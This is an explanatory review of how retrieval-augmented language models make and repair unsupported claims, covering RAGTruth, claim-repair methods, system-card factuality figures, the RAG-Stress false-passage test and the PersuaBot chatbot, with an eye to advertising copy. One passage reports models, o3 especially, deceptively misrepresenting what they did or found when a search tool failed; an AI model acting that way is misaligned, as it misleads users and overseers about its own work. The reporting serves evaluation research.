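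## Finding and repairing unsupported claims after retrieval

Even with the right documents in its prompt, a language model writes some claims that the documents don't support. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, *RAGTruth*, that can be used to study how to find these claims and what to do with them. They collected 17,790 texts from six language models from 2023 and paid people to mark every unsupported passage.

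### Restaurant descriptions in RAGTruth

The models in RAGTruth answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from their records on the review site Yelp. Every prompt included the source material. With no comparison to prompts that lacked it, RAGTruth can measure how many errors remain but not how many the sources prevented.

The restaurant task, which Niu and colleagues call data-to-text writing, comes closest to marketing copy. Each record had fields such as parking, reservations, music and ambience, along with up to three customer reviews. The researchers prompted the model to write "an objective overview" of 100 to 200 words and not to make up information. A marketer would ask for more enthusiasm, so these texts are probably tamer than advertisements.

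Two people independently marked the unsupported passages in each text. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a text contained any, and 78.8% of the time on the exact passages. They found at least one unsupported passage in 68.6% of the restaurant descriptions, 29.1% of the answers to questions, and about 30% of the news summaries.

The 68.6% is an average over models with very different rates. The four open models (three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral) included at least one unsupported claim in 84 to 95% of their restaurant descriptions. GPT-3.5 did so in 26% and GPT-4 in 28%.

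Many of the errors are ones a hurried copywriter might make. One record listed takeaway, but the description mentioned "takeout and delivery options". A reviewer praised a bar's "amazing happy hour", and the description said happy hour ran from 4 to 7 pm every day. Some additions may have been true, such as a statement that a restaurant accepts credit cards. The annotators still counted these as unsupported but labeled them separately. About 10% of the unsupported passages in the restaurant descriptions have that label.

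Blank fields accounted for 59% of GPT-4's unsupported passages in this task. If a record has no entry for Wi-Fi, for example, a model may write that the restaurant doesn't offer it. Without these errors, GPT-4 would have had fewer than half as many unsupported passages as GPT-3.5. Deleting empty fields from the record before giving it to the model would probably prevent most of them and takes almost no effort.

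Even the human counts are probably too low. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model recheck 2,675 texts from RAGTruth's test set, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 texts where the model's labels differed from the original ones. After their review, 3.1 times as many passages were marked as unsupported, and 1.68 times as many texts contained at least one. That would raise the share of texts with an unsupported passage from about 35% to nearly 60%. More than half of the added passages were overclaims, either generalisations that went beyond the source or inferences stated as fact. The reviewers may have leaned towards the model's labels, because they checked only the texts where those labels differed from the originals. However, a separate re-annotation of 408 of the texts also found more unsupported passages, with a tenfold increase in the number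 marked.

### Newer models on the same records

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gave newer models the same three tasks, using up to 150 of RAGTruth's sources for each. OpenAI's o3-mini did the judging. Its prompt included the six older texts about the same restaurant or article, together with the human labels. These examples raised its balanced accuracy on restaurant descriptions from 75.1% to 85.1%. The software company Vectara runs the benchmark, and Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) lists results for 46 models, including these:

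| Model | News summaries with unsupported content | Answers to questions | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.7% | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12.7% | 10.1% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |

The rates of 68.6% and 4.7% are not directly comparable. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both studies, and its rate on restaurant descriptions dropped from 26% to 15.3%, even though Tamber and colleagues had removed the sources on which none of the original six models made an error. Some of the drop may be real, because they used a later version of the model and a stricter prompt. But some of it is probably an artefact of the judge, o3-mini, which tended to miss unsupported content when the researchers tested it on another set of summaries.

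The comparison between tasks is more reliable because the same judge graded all three tasks. Restaurant descriptions are no longer unusually hard for the best models in the table, but they are still by far the hardest task for the small Llama model. All of these models are more than a year old.

### Deleting, substituting and rewriting

Once a checker has flagged a claim, the simplest repair is to delete it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared this with two gentler repairs. They didn't generate any new texts. They took the 2,700 texts in RAGTruth's test set, all by the 2023 models, and processed them as follows:

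1. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, trained on other RAGTruth texts, flagged 916 texts as containing something unsupported.
2. A rule-based program split these into 7,926 claims.
3. A verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, compared each claim with the source and estimated the probability that the source supported it.
4. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5 went to repair.

The detector selected 916 texts, of which 578 were restaurant descriptions. According to RAGTruth's original labels, 740 of the 916 contained at least one unsupported claim and 176 did not. The detector also missed 203 faulty texts, which went unrepaired. The detector came from the best of five training runs, one of which had failed, so a typical run might have selected texts less accurately.

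*Deletion* removes every flagged claim. *Substitution* replaces the claim with the source passage that shares the most words with it. *Rewriting* uses a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to reword the claim. A replacement can't introduce numbers, dates or names that are missing from the source, and the verifier has to accept it. If a rewrite fails, the system tries substitution, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

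The restaurant description in record 5692 contained the sentence "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The verifier assigned this sentence a 0.01 probability of being supported.

- Deletion removed the whole sentence.
- Substitution replaced it with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming".
- Rewriting shortened it to "The ambiance is classy and casual."

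Rewriting did best here. The record presumably described the restaurant as classy and casual but not as upscale or trendy, in which case deletion removed a supported detail along with the unsupported ones. Substitution made the text unsuitable for promoting the restaurant because it replaced a compliment with a complaint. The complaint passed both checks because it was in the source, most likely in a customer review, and the study counts it as a claim kept. A marketing team using this method would have to restrict which parts of the source set could supply replacements.

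Three language models then judged whether each text contained anything unsupported before and after repair. One of them, Qwen-2.5-32B, was also the verifier, so its verdicts aren't an independent check on the repairs. The other two, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B, played no part in choosing or approving the repairs.

| | Before repair | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept, including altered ones | 7,926 | 4,912 (62.0%) | 5,678 (71.6%) | 6,284 (79.3%) |
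| Claims deleted | 0 | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Average share of text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Texts with unsupported content, according to Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| The same, according to Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| The same, according to Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |

Even with rewriting, the gentlest repair, the system deleted more than half of the flagged claims. It accepted only 913 rewrites, fell back on substitution for 459 claims, and deleted the other 1,642.

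Every repair helped with all three judges, and deletion helped most, though Llama's small difference between substitution and rewriting could be due to chance. The size of the improvement varied widely. Deletion lowered the text-level rate by 39 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 26 with Llama and 4 with Gemma. Qwen's larger figure may partly result from the model judging its own decisions, but its labels also matched RAGTruth's human labels best on the original texts, though still weakly. Gemma is close to useless as a judge here because it flagged nearly everything.

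Deletion may also lead because it leaves fewer claims, so the text has fewer chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and every text had the average number of claims, Llama's figures would imply that about 25% of claims were unsupported before repair, 18% after deletion, 17% after substitution and 16% after rewriting. This rough calculation suggests that the claims left after deletion were no better supported than those left after substitution or rewriting.

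Mulakkayala and colleagues themselves warn that a system can score arbitrarily well on this kind of measure by deleting more. The same concern applies to *HallucinationHunter*, which tries to trace each claim to a passage in the source and marks or removes those it can't. It reports consistent gains in factuality on four benchmarks, including RAGTruth, without rejecting any texts outright, but a buyer would also need to know how much of each text was kept.

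### What the human labels show about deletion

RAGTruth's human labels provide a way to assess deletion without a language-model judge. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to their exact place in the original texts. Human annotators had marked at least part of 1,206 of these (17.4%) as unsupported. The verifier flagged 1,035 of the 1,206. Deleting everything it flagged would leave 4,337 claims, including the 171 unsupported claims it missed (3.9%).

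This is a much better result than Llama's verdicts imply. Llama flagged unsupported content in 78.4% of the texts that the annotators had marked as clean, which is too strict by the standard of the human labels. However, if Yu and colleagues are right about the passages the annotators missed, those labels were too lenient. The true rate after deletion is probably between 3.9% and Llama's 18%. No similar estimate is possible for the other two repairs, because nobody has labelled the substituted and rewritten sentences by hand.

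### Good claims lost to the verifier

The verifier achieved this by flagging claims very readily. Of the 2,584 matched claims it flagged, the annotators had left 1,549 (60%) unmarked. If the annotators were right, the verifier flagged 27% of all supported claims.

The average text had 8.7 claims, and deletion removed 3.3 of them. About two of those, or 60%, would have been fine to keep. The 60% is better treated as an upper estimate, because some unmarked claims were surely unsupported, given how many passages Yu and colleagues added. The obvious next step is to check the verifier's flags against the newer labels, which nobody has done.

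The damage is clearest in the 176 texts without any marked errors. The system edited 83.5% of them. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each text it edited. Across all 176, it removed about a quarter of the text, while rewriting removed only a tenth.

If the verifier were equally accurate on the desk lamp description, with its nine supported and three unsupported claims, it would flag about five of the twelve. Roughly half of those would be accurate selling points, such as the folding arm or the USB port. Deleting the flagged claims would leave about seven, with a fair chance that one of them was still wrong. A lawyer might accept losing accurate selling points to remove most of the unsupported claims, but a copywriter probably wouldn't.

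Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired texts were fluent, complete or useful, and nobody has tested whether they are still persuasive. The share of text kept is a poor substitute for these tests, as the scattered menu shows.

Lowering the verifier's threshold so that it flagged only claims with a probability of support below 0.1 would avoid flagging another 451 claims that the annotators considered supported, but it would also let through 83 more that they had marked as unsupported. A shop might accept that risk for claims about a lamp's colour but not about its effect on eyesight, so it would make sense to set a higher threshold for claims about health, price or guarantees.

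A better checker would also help, but perhaps less than hoped. The verifier's balanced accuracy works out to about 79%. The best models in Bergeron and colleagues' comparison reached about 86%, but on different claims, drawn from RAGTruth. Suppose a checker caught 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 14% of supported ones. With 17.4% of claims unsupported, 44% of its flags would still be wrong, because most claims are supported.

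### Alternatives to automatic repair

The repair study applied the same procedure to every flagged claim, but the right repair depends on the fault. The figure in the lamp's five-year guarantee has to be corrected from the record, an overclaim only has to be reworded, and an invented customer has to be removed. PersuaBot, a system for persuasive dialogue, searches for real evidence to replace fabricated claims. To prevent unsupported claims, Baidu has trained an advertising model to stay closer to the advertiser's page.

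Another option is to leave the text alone and show the flags to an editor. The checker that Yu and colleagues built suits this because it quotes the part of the source that supports or contradicts each claim. Using GPT-4o mini, it cost about one cent per text. An editor could clear a wrongly flagged selling point in seconds. However, the checker's main known weakness is that it can miss changes in certainty. This is a problem for advertising, because an overclaim such as "prevents" in place of "may reduce" might never be flagged.

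A system can also avoid repair by writing more than one draft and choosing between them. Niu and colleagues trained a detector on RAGTruth and used it to choose between two texts written from the same source by different models. With a small Llama 2 model and Mistral, picking at random gave a text with unsupported content 52.4% of the time. Picking the text with fewer flagged passages lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only texts with no flagged passages lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 sources with no acceptable text. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accepting only unflagged texts lowered the rate from 9.8% to 4.8% and left only two sources with no acceptable text.

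These rates come from the human labels and combine all three tasks, so they may be too optimistic for restaurant descriptions. But the chosen text is always a complete draft written by a model, without gaps or an out-of-place complaint about the menu. For copy that must stay appealing, it seems sensible to generate several drafts, choose the one with the fewest flags, and have an editor handle the remaining flags.

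## Current models with and without search

The models used in RAGTruth date from 2023, and newer ones get far fewer facts wrong even without retrieval. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with GPT-5 in August 2025, compares the same models with and without web search.

### Long answers with browsing on and off

OpenAI took its prompts from two public tests. The LongFact prompts are for detailed answers about either broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and the FActScore prompts are for biographies. OpenAI ran five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, on both tests with and without a browsing tool.

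OpenAI's o3, one of the five, also did the judging. It listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, two charts from the card, give these claim-level error rates:

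| Model | Concepts, off → on | Objects, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing lowered 13 of the 15 rates. It helped most with biographies, where it cut the error rate by 73% to 86%. It helped much less with broad concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing than without. This fits the earlier point that models mostly get rare facts wrong, and most facts about small businesses are probably rare in the training data.

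The choice of model mattered at least as much as browsing. GPT-5 Thinking without browsing had a lower error rate than o3 with browsing on all three sets of prompts. Nature pointed out that GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, had an error rate of 1.1% on objects without browsing. GPT-5 Thinking's was 1.4%. GPT-4o may have written shorter or safer answers, but the charts don't show how many claims each model made, so they also can't show whether browsing reduced the number of false claims per answer or just added true ones.

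These rates measure factuality rather than grounding, because the judge compared each claim with whatever it found on the web, which may not have included the pages the model had read. When the model also searches the web, it and the judge may find the same wrong page, and the judge will then approve the error. The true benefit of browsing could therefore be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

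### Newer system cards

The GPT-5 card also includes a test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, but gives results only with browsing on. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The judge was a language model with web access. People who checked the claims independently agreed with the judge 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it tended to side with the judge.

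Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking got fewer than 1% of claims wrong in each of five subject areas, including business and marketing research. That area is the closest of these tests to advertising, though researching a market is a different task from writing copy for it. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate would still leave at least one error in about 11% of product descriptions with twelve claims each.

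Progress is hard to follow from one card to the next, and comparisons within one card are much safer. AIgazine, a news site, reports from the December card that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. In August, its figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim-level rate fell by about three quarters while the response-level rate rose by about half. An improved model wouldn't produce that pattern, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the judge or the way it counted claims.

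OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use a different test. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and had the new model answer instead. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI chose these cases because they were hard, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Neither card compares results with browsing on and off, so the best figures for that comparison are for models more than a year old. A model that already gets about 99% of claims right without browsing has little room to improve with search on familiar topics.

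### Documents and citations

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, measures grounding more directly. Each prompt contains a long document and an instruction to answer only from it. Three language models from different companies judge the answers. They first disqualify any that don't properly address the request, so that a model can't score well by being evasive. An advertisement reduced to "Choose from three brightness levels" would probably be disqualified. They then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers.

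A later FACTS suite added tests of web search, recall from memory, and answering questions about images. The memory and search tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show what search contributes.

Web search also lets a model cite the pages it used. Nature reported that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o. Search should prevent most invented citations, because the model can copy the address of a real page. But that page may not support the sentence that cites it, as Min and colleagues found with Perplexity's citations. A marketing team would need to open the links or have a checker compare each sentence with the page it cites.

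### When search doesn't find the answer

Retrieval can only help with facts that the model lacks and the search finds. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, use this idea to train models when to answer and when to decline. They ask a model the same question several times without documents, and count the answer as known if it is right often enough. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the correct answer. That gives four cases, each with its own ideal response:

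| | The passages contain the answer | The passages don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Answer | Answer from memory and ignore the passages |
| **The model doesn't know it** | Answer from the passages | Say "I don't know" |

In the last case, ERA's training penalises even a correct answer, because it could only be a lucky guess. The Farley listing seems to be an example of this case. In an advertisement, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to leave the claim out, which a model can do only if the brief doesn't require it.

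OpenAI tested how models respond when search fails by giving them questions that required browsing, then disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented what the model had done or found. The rate was 11% for GPT-5 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In a similar test for the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both models used maximum reasoning effort.

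This failure could be especially awkward for a company that produces advertisements automatically, because an editor would see finished copy from a supposedly grounded system, with no sign that the search had returned nothing. It would be safer for the software around the model to detect the error and stop than to rely on the model to report it.

### When the page is wrong

Even a successful search can add an error if the page is false. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a false passage makes a model abandon an answer it had right. They tested fifteen systems, including several from 2026, on three collections of general-knowledge questions. The procedure had four steps:

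1. The model answered each question without any documents.
2. The researchers took a passage that supported the correct answer and changed one statement so that it supported a particular wrong answer.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage.
4. Software checked whether the response now matched the planted answer.

They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in the first step:

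misleading rate = (correct answers replaced by the planted one) / (all answers that were correct without documents).

This excludes errors that the model would have made anyway. The researchers supplied the passages and turned off live search, so the test covers how models use evidence but not how well they find it.

Each model answered under two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even when they appeared mistaken. The soft instruction allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge when the documents contradicted that knowledge. In one example, the correct answer was Tomb Raider, but the passage had been altered to support Uncharted. The model answered Tomb Raider under the soft instruction and Uncharted under the strict one.

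The rates below are for TriviaQA, one of the three collections, averaged over the three places in the passage where the researchers put the false statement.

| System | Misled under the strict instruction | Misled under the soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Average of seven large models, including these three | 21.9% | 9.8% |
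| Average of four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The strict instruction more than doubled the misleading rate for the large models. It made almost no difference when the passages were correct, where these models averaged about 90% accuracy under either instruction. A separate check on 500 questions with two small models also found no clear evidence that the strict instruction helped them correct their own mistakes.

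The 90% figure also means that about one response in ten didn't match the right answer, even though the passage contained it. Some of these mismatches arose because the software that compared the answers could miss an alternative name, but in others the model probably overlooked the evidence or gave its own answer instead.

The search agents did worst, although developers had trained them specifically to look things up. Such training may make a model rely on whatever it finds, but the comparison can't establish this because the agents also differ from the large models in other ways.

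The position of the false statement had a smaller effect. Across all fifteen systems, the strict misleading rate was 37.0% when the statement came at the end of the passage, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A follow-up with two models confirmed only that, under the strict instruction, the misleading rate was higher at the end than at the other positions.

People reviewed 1,000 of the altered passages, and 88.1% met all four requirements: the passage had to support the planted answer, keep the original relation between the facts, read fluently and not give away the correct answer. The gap between the two instructions was slightly larger when Zhou and colleagues counted only the passages that met all four.

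A checker that compares text only with its source set would mark every planted answer as supported, as it would the Gouda figure. RAG-Stress, by contrast, can separate the errors a passage introduced from those the model would have made without it.

A misleading rate of 20% means that, when the retrieved passage is false, the model loses 20% of its correct answers. If 2% of retrieved passages were false, GPT-5.6 would lose about 0.4% of its correct answers under the strict instruction and 0.2% under the soft one. This risk is small for a well-kept product database. It is larger for web pages about food, health or claims that something is "the world's favourite", because such pages often copy one another's mistakes.

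These pieces fit together in a rough formula for the change in accuracy that retrieval brings:

gain = u × g − k × m,

where u is the share of facts that the model lacks but search supplies, g is the share of those it then gets right, k is the share of facts it already knew but for which search returns a false page, and m is the misleading rate. Suppose g is 90%, k is 2% and m is 20%. If search supplies 20% of the facts in a biography of an obscure person, accuracy rises by 17.6 percentage points. If it supplies only 1% of the facts in an essay on a familiar concept, accuracy rises by 0.5 points. A few more false pages would turn that small gain into a loss.

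Web pages can also contradict each other, and an instruction to trust the documents doesn't specify which one to trust. Choosing the figure that appears on the most pages works poorly when several sites have copied the same number. For advertising, it seems best to rank the sources in advance, for example by putting the product record above the shop's old web copy, and to have the model flag conflicts to an editor instead of resolving them silently.

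Instructing a model never to contradict its source is still reasonable for some claims. Training gives a model no useful information about a particular lamp's guarantee, so it should take the guarantee from the product record. But what it learned in training may be more reliable than a shop's website on whether a lamp can prevent eye strain, and a prompt that forbids it to disagree with the website keeps it from using that information.

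### From factual answers to advertisements

Nearly all of these tests ask for accurate information, and most let the model choose which facts to include. Persuasive briefs often call for particular facts, as does SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each ask for one specific fact. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, although fewer than 4% of its claims in long answers were wrong. This is partly because SimpleQA is harder than the long-form tests, and partly because a model writing a long answer can leave out facts it isn't sure of, such as a birthday in a biography. It has less freedom to do that when a user requests a specific fact for a persuasive text, such as the distance to the nearest school.

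Strict output requirements can also increase fabrication. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about images that it had removed from the prompt. The model answered anyway 54% of the time, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt also had strict output requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer. GPT-5.1 Thinking did so about 34% of the time with either kind of prompt. The GPT-5.2 result agrees with the earlier finding that models invent an answer when a form has a required field. The comparison also shows that a newer model can be worse in this respect while making fewer errors overall.

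Experiments on political conversations suggest that instructing a model to persuade may also lower its accuracy. None of the browsing tests included such an instruction, so error rates in sales copy are probably higher than those the tests measured.

Search is likely to help most with public facts that the model doesn't know, such as which schools are near Farley. It can't find a guarantee that exists only in the shop's records, so the shop has to supply that record.

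## PersuaBot: replacing invented evidence with retrieved facts

In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) tested PersuaBot, a chatbot that searches for real evidence to replace whatever its language model has made up. Unlike most studies of persuasive text, theirs included a condition without retrieval. They measured both how persuasive the replies were and how many of the claims in them had support, so the experiment also helps show whether greater accuracy makes replies less persuasive. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the error rates are mostly of historical interest now.

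### From Maria to Maha and Maya

When a language model tried to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children, it invented a girl named Maria. She lived in extreme poverty and had dropped out of school to help her family, until the charity's education programmes let her return. Nothing in the source set mentioned her. A system that only deletes unsupported claims would cut Maria and leave the reply without a story. PersuaBot looks for a real story to do the same job:

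1. The language model drafts a reply without any retrieved material.
2. A second prompt splits the draft into sections and labels each with its persuasive strategy, such as "tell an impact story". The model makes up the labels as it goes, so nobody has to write a list of strategies in advance.
3. The system breaks each section into claims, searches the source set for evidence on each one, and has the model judge whether the evidence supports it. It skips sections that make no factual claims.
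4. For a section with an unsupported claim, another prompt writes a new search query from the strategy and the kind of information the section was trying to give.
5. If the user has asked a question, a parallel search looks for the answer.
6. The model rewrites the whole reply, using the list of strategies and the retrieved facts. Its instructions forbid it to add other facts.

Step 4 is the main new idea. A search for a girl named Maria would probably find nothing useful, because she doesn't exist. PersuaBot instead searched for inspiring stories of children the charity had saved, and found Maha, aged 10, and her sister Maya, aged 16. A landmine had injured them while they collected firewood in Yemen, and the charity helped them get treatment. The rewritten reply uses their story in place of Maria's.

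If the second search also fails, PersuaBot deletes that part of the reply and sends the developer a report. In one conversation, a donor asked how the charity promotes gender equality in education, and the source set had no examples. The researchers added material from the charity's website, and the chatbot could then mention Roja, a five-year-old at an early childhood centre in Cambodia. A fundraising team might also find these reports useful, since they list evidence that donors want and the organisation hasn't supplied.

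The method preserves the type of appeal but not necessarily its emotional force. Both stories count as impact stories, but Maria's is about poverty and school, while the sisters' is about a war injury in which Maha lost an eye and a hand. The new reply also ends with the line that a donation can save more children like Maha and Maya. PersuaBot treated the corresponding sentence about Maria as non-factual and so didn't check it, although a donor could easily take it as a claim about what the money will do.

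### The experiment

In three separate tasks, the chatbots tried to persuade people to donate to Save the Children, visit Japan, and take better care of their health. The source sets came from the official websites of the charity, the Japan National Tourism Organization and the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Furumai and colleagues compared PersuaBot with three alternatives. The first was a plain model given the same task instructions but no retrieved material. The second was WikiChat, a retrieval chatbot for answering factual questions, connected to the same three source sets. The third was a fundraising chatbot with hand-designed strategies and some pre-written replies, which could do only the donation task.

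Each chatbot talked to 20 receptive and 20 resistant simulated users per task. One receptive donor was a philanthropist interested in a long-term partnership, and one resistant donor distrusted all charities. This gave 400 conversations for each language model. Three crowd workers read each conversation and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Three workers also compared each claim with at least three retrieved passages and decided whether the passages supported it. Workers checked 3,538 claims in the GPT-3.5 experiment and 1,985 in the Llama 3 experiment.

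In a separate trial, 160 people talked to a GPT-3.5 version of one of the four donation chatbots, 40 to each, and then rated it. Their conversations contained 465 claims.

Each cell below gives the share of claims with support, followed by the average persuasiveness rating.

| Task and users | Model | PersuaBot | Retrieval chatbot | Plain model | Hand-designed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation, receptive | GPT-3.5 | 100.0%, 4.0 | 100.0%, 3.9 | 79.2%, 4.0 | 81.5%, 3.7 |
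| Donation, receptive | Llama 3 | 93.0%, 3.6 | 85.0%, 2.8 | 72.4%, 3.7 | 79.2%, 3.7 |
| Donation, resistant | GPT-3.5 | 91.0%, 3.6 | 83.3%, 3.4 | 64.4%, 3.9 | 66.7%, 3.1 |
| Donation, resistant | Llama 3 | 94.8%, 3.8 | 96.7%, 2.2 | 89.2%, 3.8 | 85.4%, 2.9 |
| Travel, receptive | GPT-3.5 | 97.2%, 4.2 | 87.7%, 3.6 | 83.3%, 4.1 | – |
| Travel, receptive | Llama 3 | 90.0%, 4.2 | 90.9%, 3.0 | 87.9%, 4.3 | – |
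| Travel, resistant | GPT-3.5 | 96.6%, 4.1 | 83.9%, 3.3 | 84.9%, 3.9 | – |
| Travel, resistant | Llama 3 | 90.0%, 4.2 | 66.8%, 2.8 | 80.5%, 4.1 | – |
| Health, receptive | GPT-3.5 | 96.7%, 3.8 | 94.6%, 3.6 | 80.2%, 3.7 | – |
| Health, receptive | Llama 3 | 97.5%, 3.6 | 93.5%, 3.1 | 89.8%, 3.8 | – |
| Health, resistant | GPT-3.5 | 96.6%, 3.8 | 92.1%, 3.5 | 81.9%, 3.6 | – |
| Health, resistant | Llama 3 | 95.9%, 3.8 | 76.7%, 3.3 | 85.1%, 3.9 | – |
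| Donation, real people | GPT-3.5 | 94.3%, 3.9 | 88.8%, 3.1 | 76.1%, 3.5 | 79.9%, 3.3 |

### How much support improved

The paper's headline result is that PersuaBot achieves "up to 26.6% higher factuality than GPT-3.5". The difference is in percentage points. With resistant donors, 91.0% of PersuaBot's claims were supported, compared with 64.4% of GPT-3.5's, a relative increase of 41%. The share of unsupported claims fell by three quarters, from 35.6% to 9.0%.

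That was the largest gain of the twelve simulated comparisons. The average gain was 13.4 points. It was 17.4 with GPT-3.5 and 9.4 with Llama 3, which made fewer claims and had less to correct. With real people, the gain was 18.2 points.

Even at the improved rates, many conversations contain an unsupported claim. The GPT-3.5 conversations averaged about nine claims each. If 9% of claims were unsupported, and each claim's chance of being unsupported were independent of the others, 57% of conversations would contain at least one unsupported claim.

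Ordinary retrieval was less dependable. The retrieval chatbot beat the plain model by only 6 points on average, and did worse in three of the twelve comparisons, all with resistant users. Furumai and colleagues think that when the chatbot ran out of suitable facts, it kept trying to persuade and filled the gap itself. (They also write that PersuaBot had the highest share of supported claims in every experiment, but the retrieval chatbot was slightly ahead in two.)

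One of the plain model's conversations shows how a listener can prompt a false claim. A simulated donor was interested in military history, and GPT-3.5 wrote, correctly or not, that Save the Children had no programmes for war memorials. The donor replied as if such programmes existed and asked about recent projects. GPT-3.5 then described a new project to restore a memorial in a community affected by conflict. An advertisement has no listener to prompt the model in this way, so error rates from conversations may not apply to advertisements.

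The gains are in grounding, and some of the plain model's unsupported claims may have been true. That model could draw on anything it learned in training, but the workers judged its claims against retrieved passages, apparently from the same official websites that supplied PersuaBot's facts. The results also omit each chatbot's claim count, so the number of unsupported claims per conversation is unknown.

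### Whether replacement keeps a reply persuasive

Furumai and colleagues argue that deleting false claims makes a reply less persuasive, and that replacing them with retrieved facts avoids this loss. Their experiment supports the point about replacement much better than the one about deletion.

PersuaBot was more persuasive than the plain model in five simulated comparisons, less persuasive in five and tied in two. The average difference was 0.01 points. Each comparison had only 20 conversations per chatbot, so a gap of up to about 0.4 points could be chance, and the individual results are weak evidence. Across all twelve comparisons, an average loss of more than about 0.2 points looks unlikely. The largest loss, from 3.9 to 3.6, came in the same comparison as the headline gain in support.

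Real people rated PersuaBot 0.4 points higher than the plain model. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 95% margin of error on that difference is also about 0.4, so the difference is weak evidence that replacing invented claims with retrieved facts made the chatbot more persuasive.

Workers rating the simulated conversations were told that they didn't need to consider factual accuracy. If anything, this favoured the plain model, since an invented story could score as well as a real one. PersuaBot still kept up with it, despite having to use real stories. But these ratings couldn't capture the damage that Furumai and colleagues expect when a donor discovers a lie. Evidence that people and models persuade better when they argue for the truth is mixed, with different analyses in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) giving different answers.

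No version of PersuaBot deleted unsupported claims without replacing them. The closest comparison is with the retrieval chatbot, which was less persuasive than the plain model in all twelve simulated comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. That fits the argument, but the retrieval chatbot also differed in other ways. Its designers had built it to answer questions, and one participant complained of having to coax it into saying anything positive about the charity. In its worst result, with Llama 3 and resistant donors, it probably strayed off topic, since its relevance rating fell to 2.0, compared with 3.7 for the plain model.

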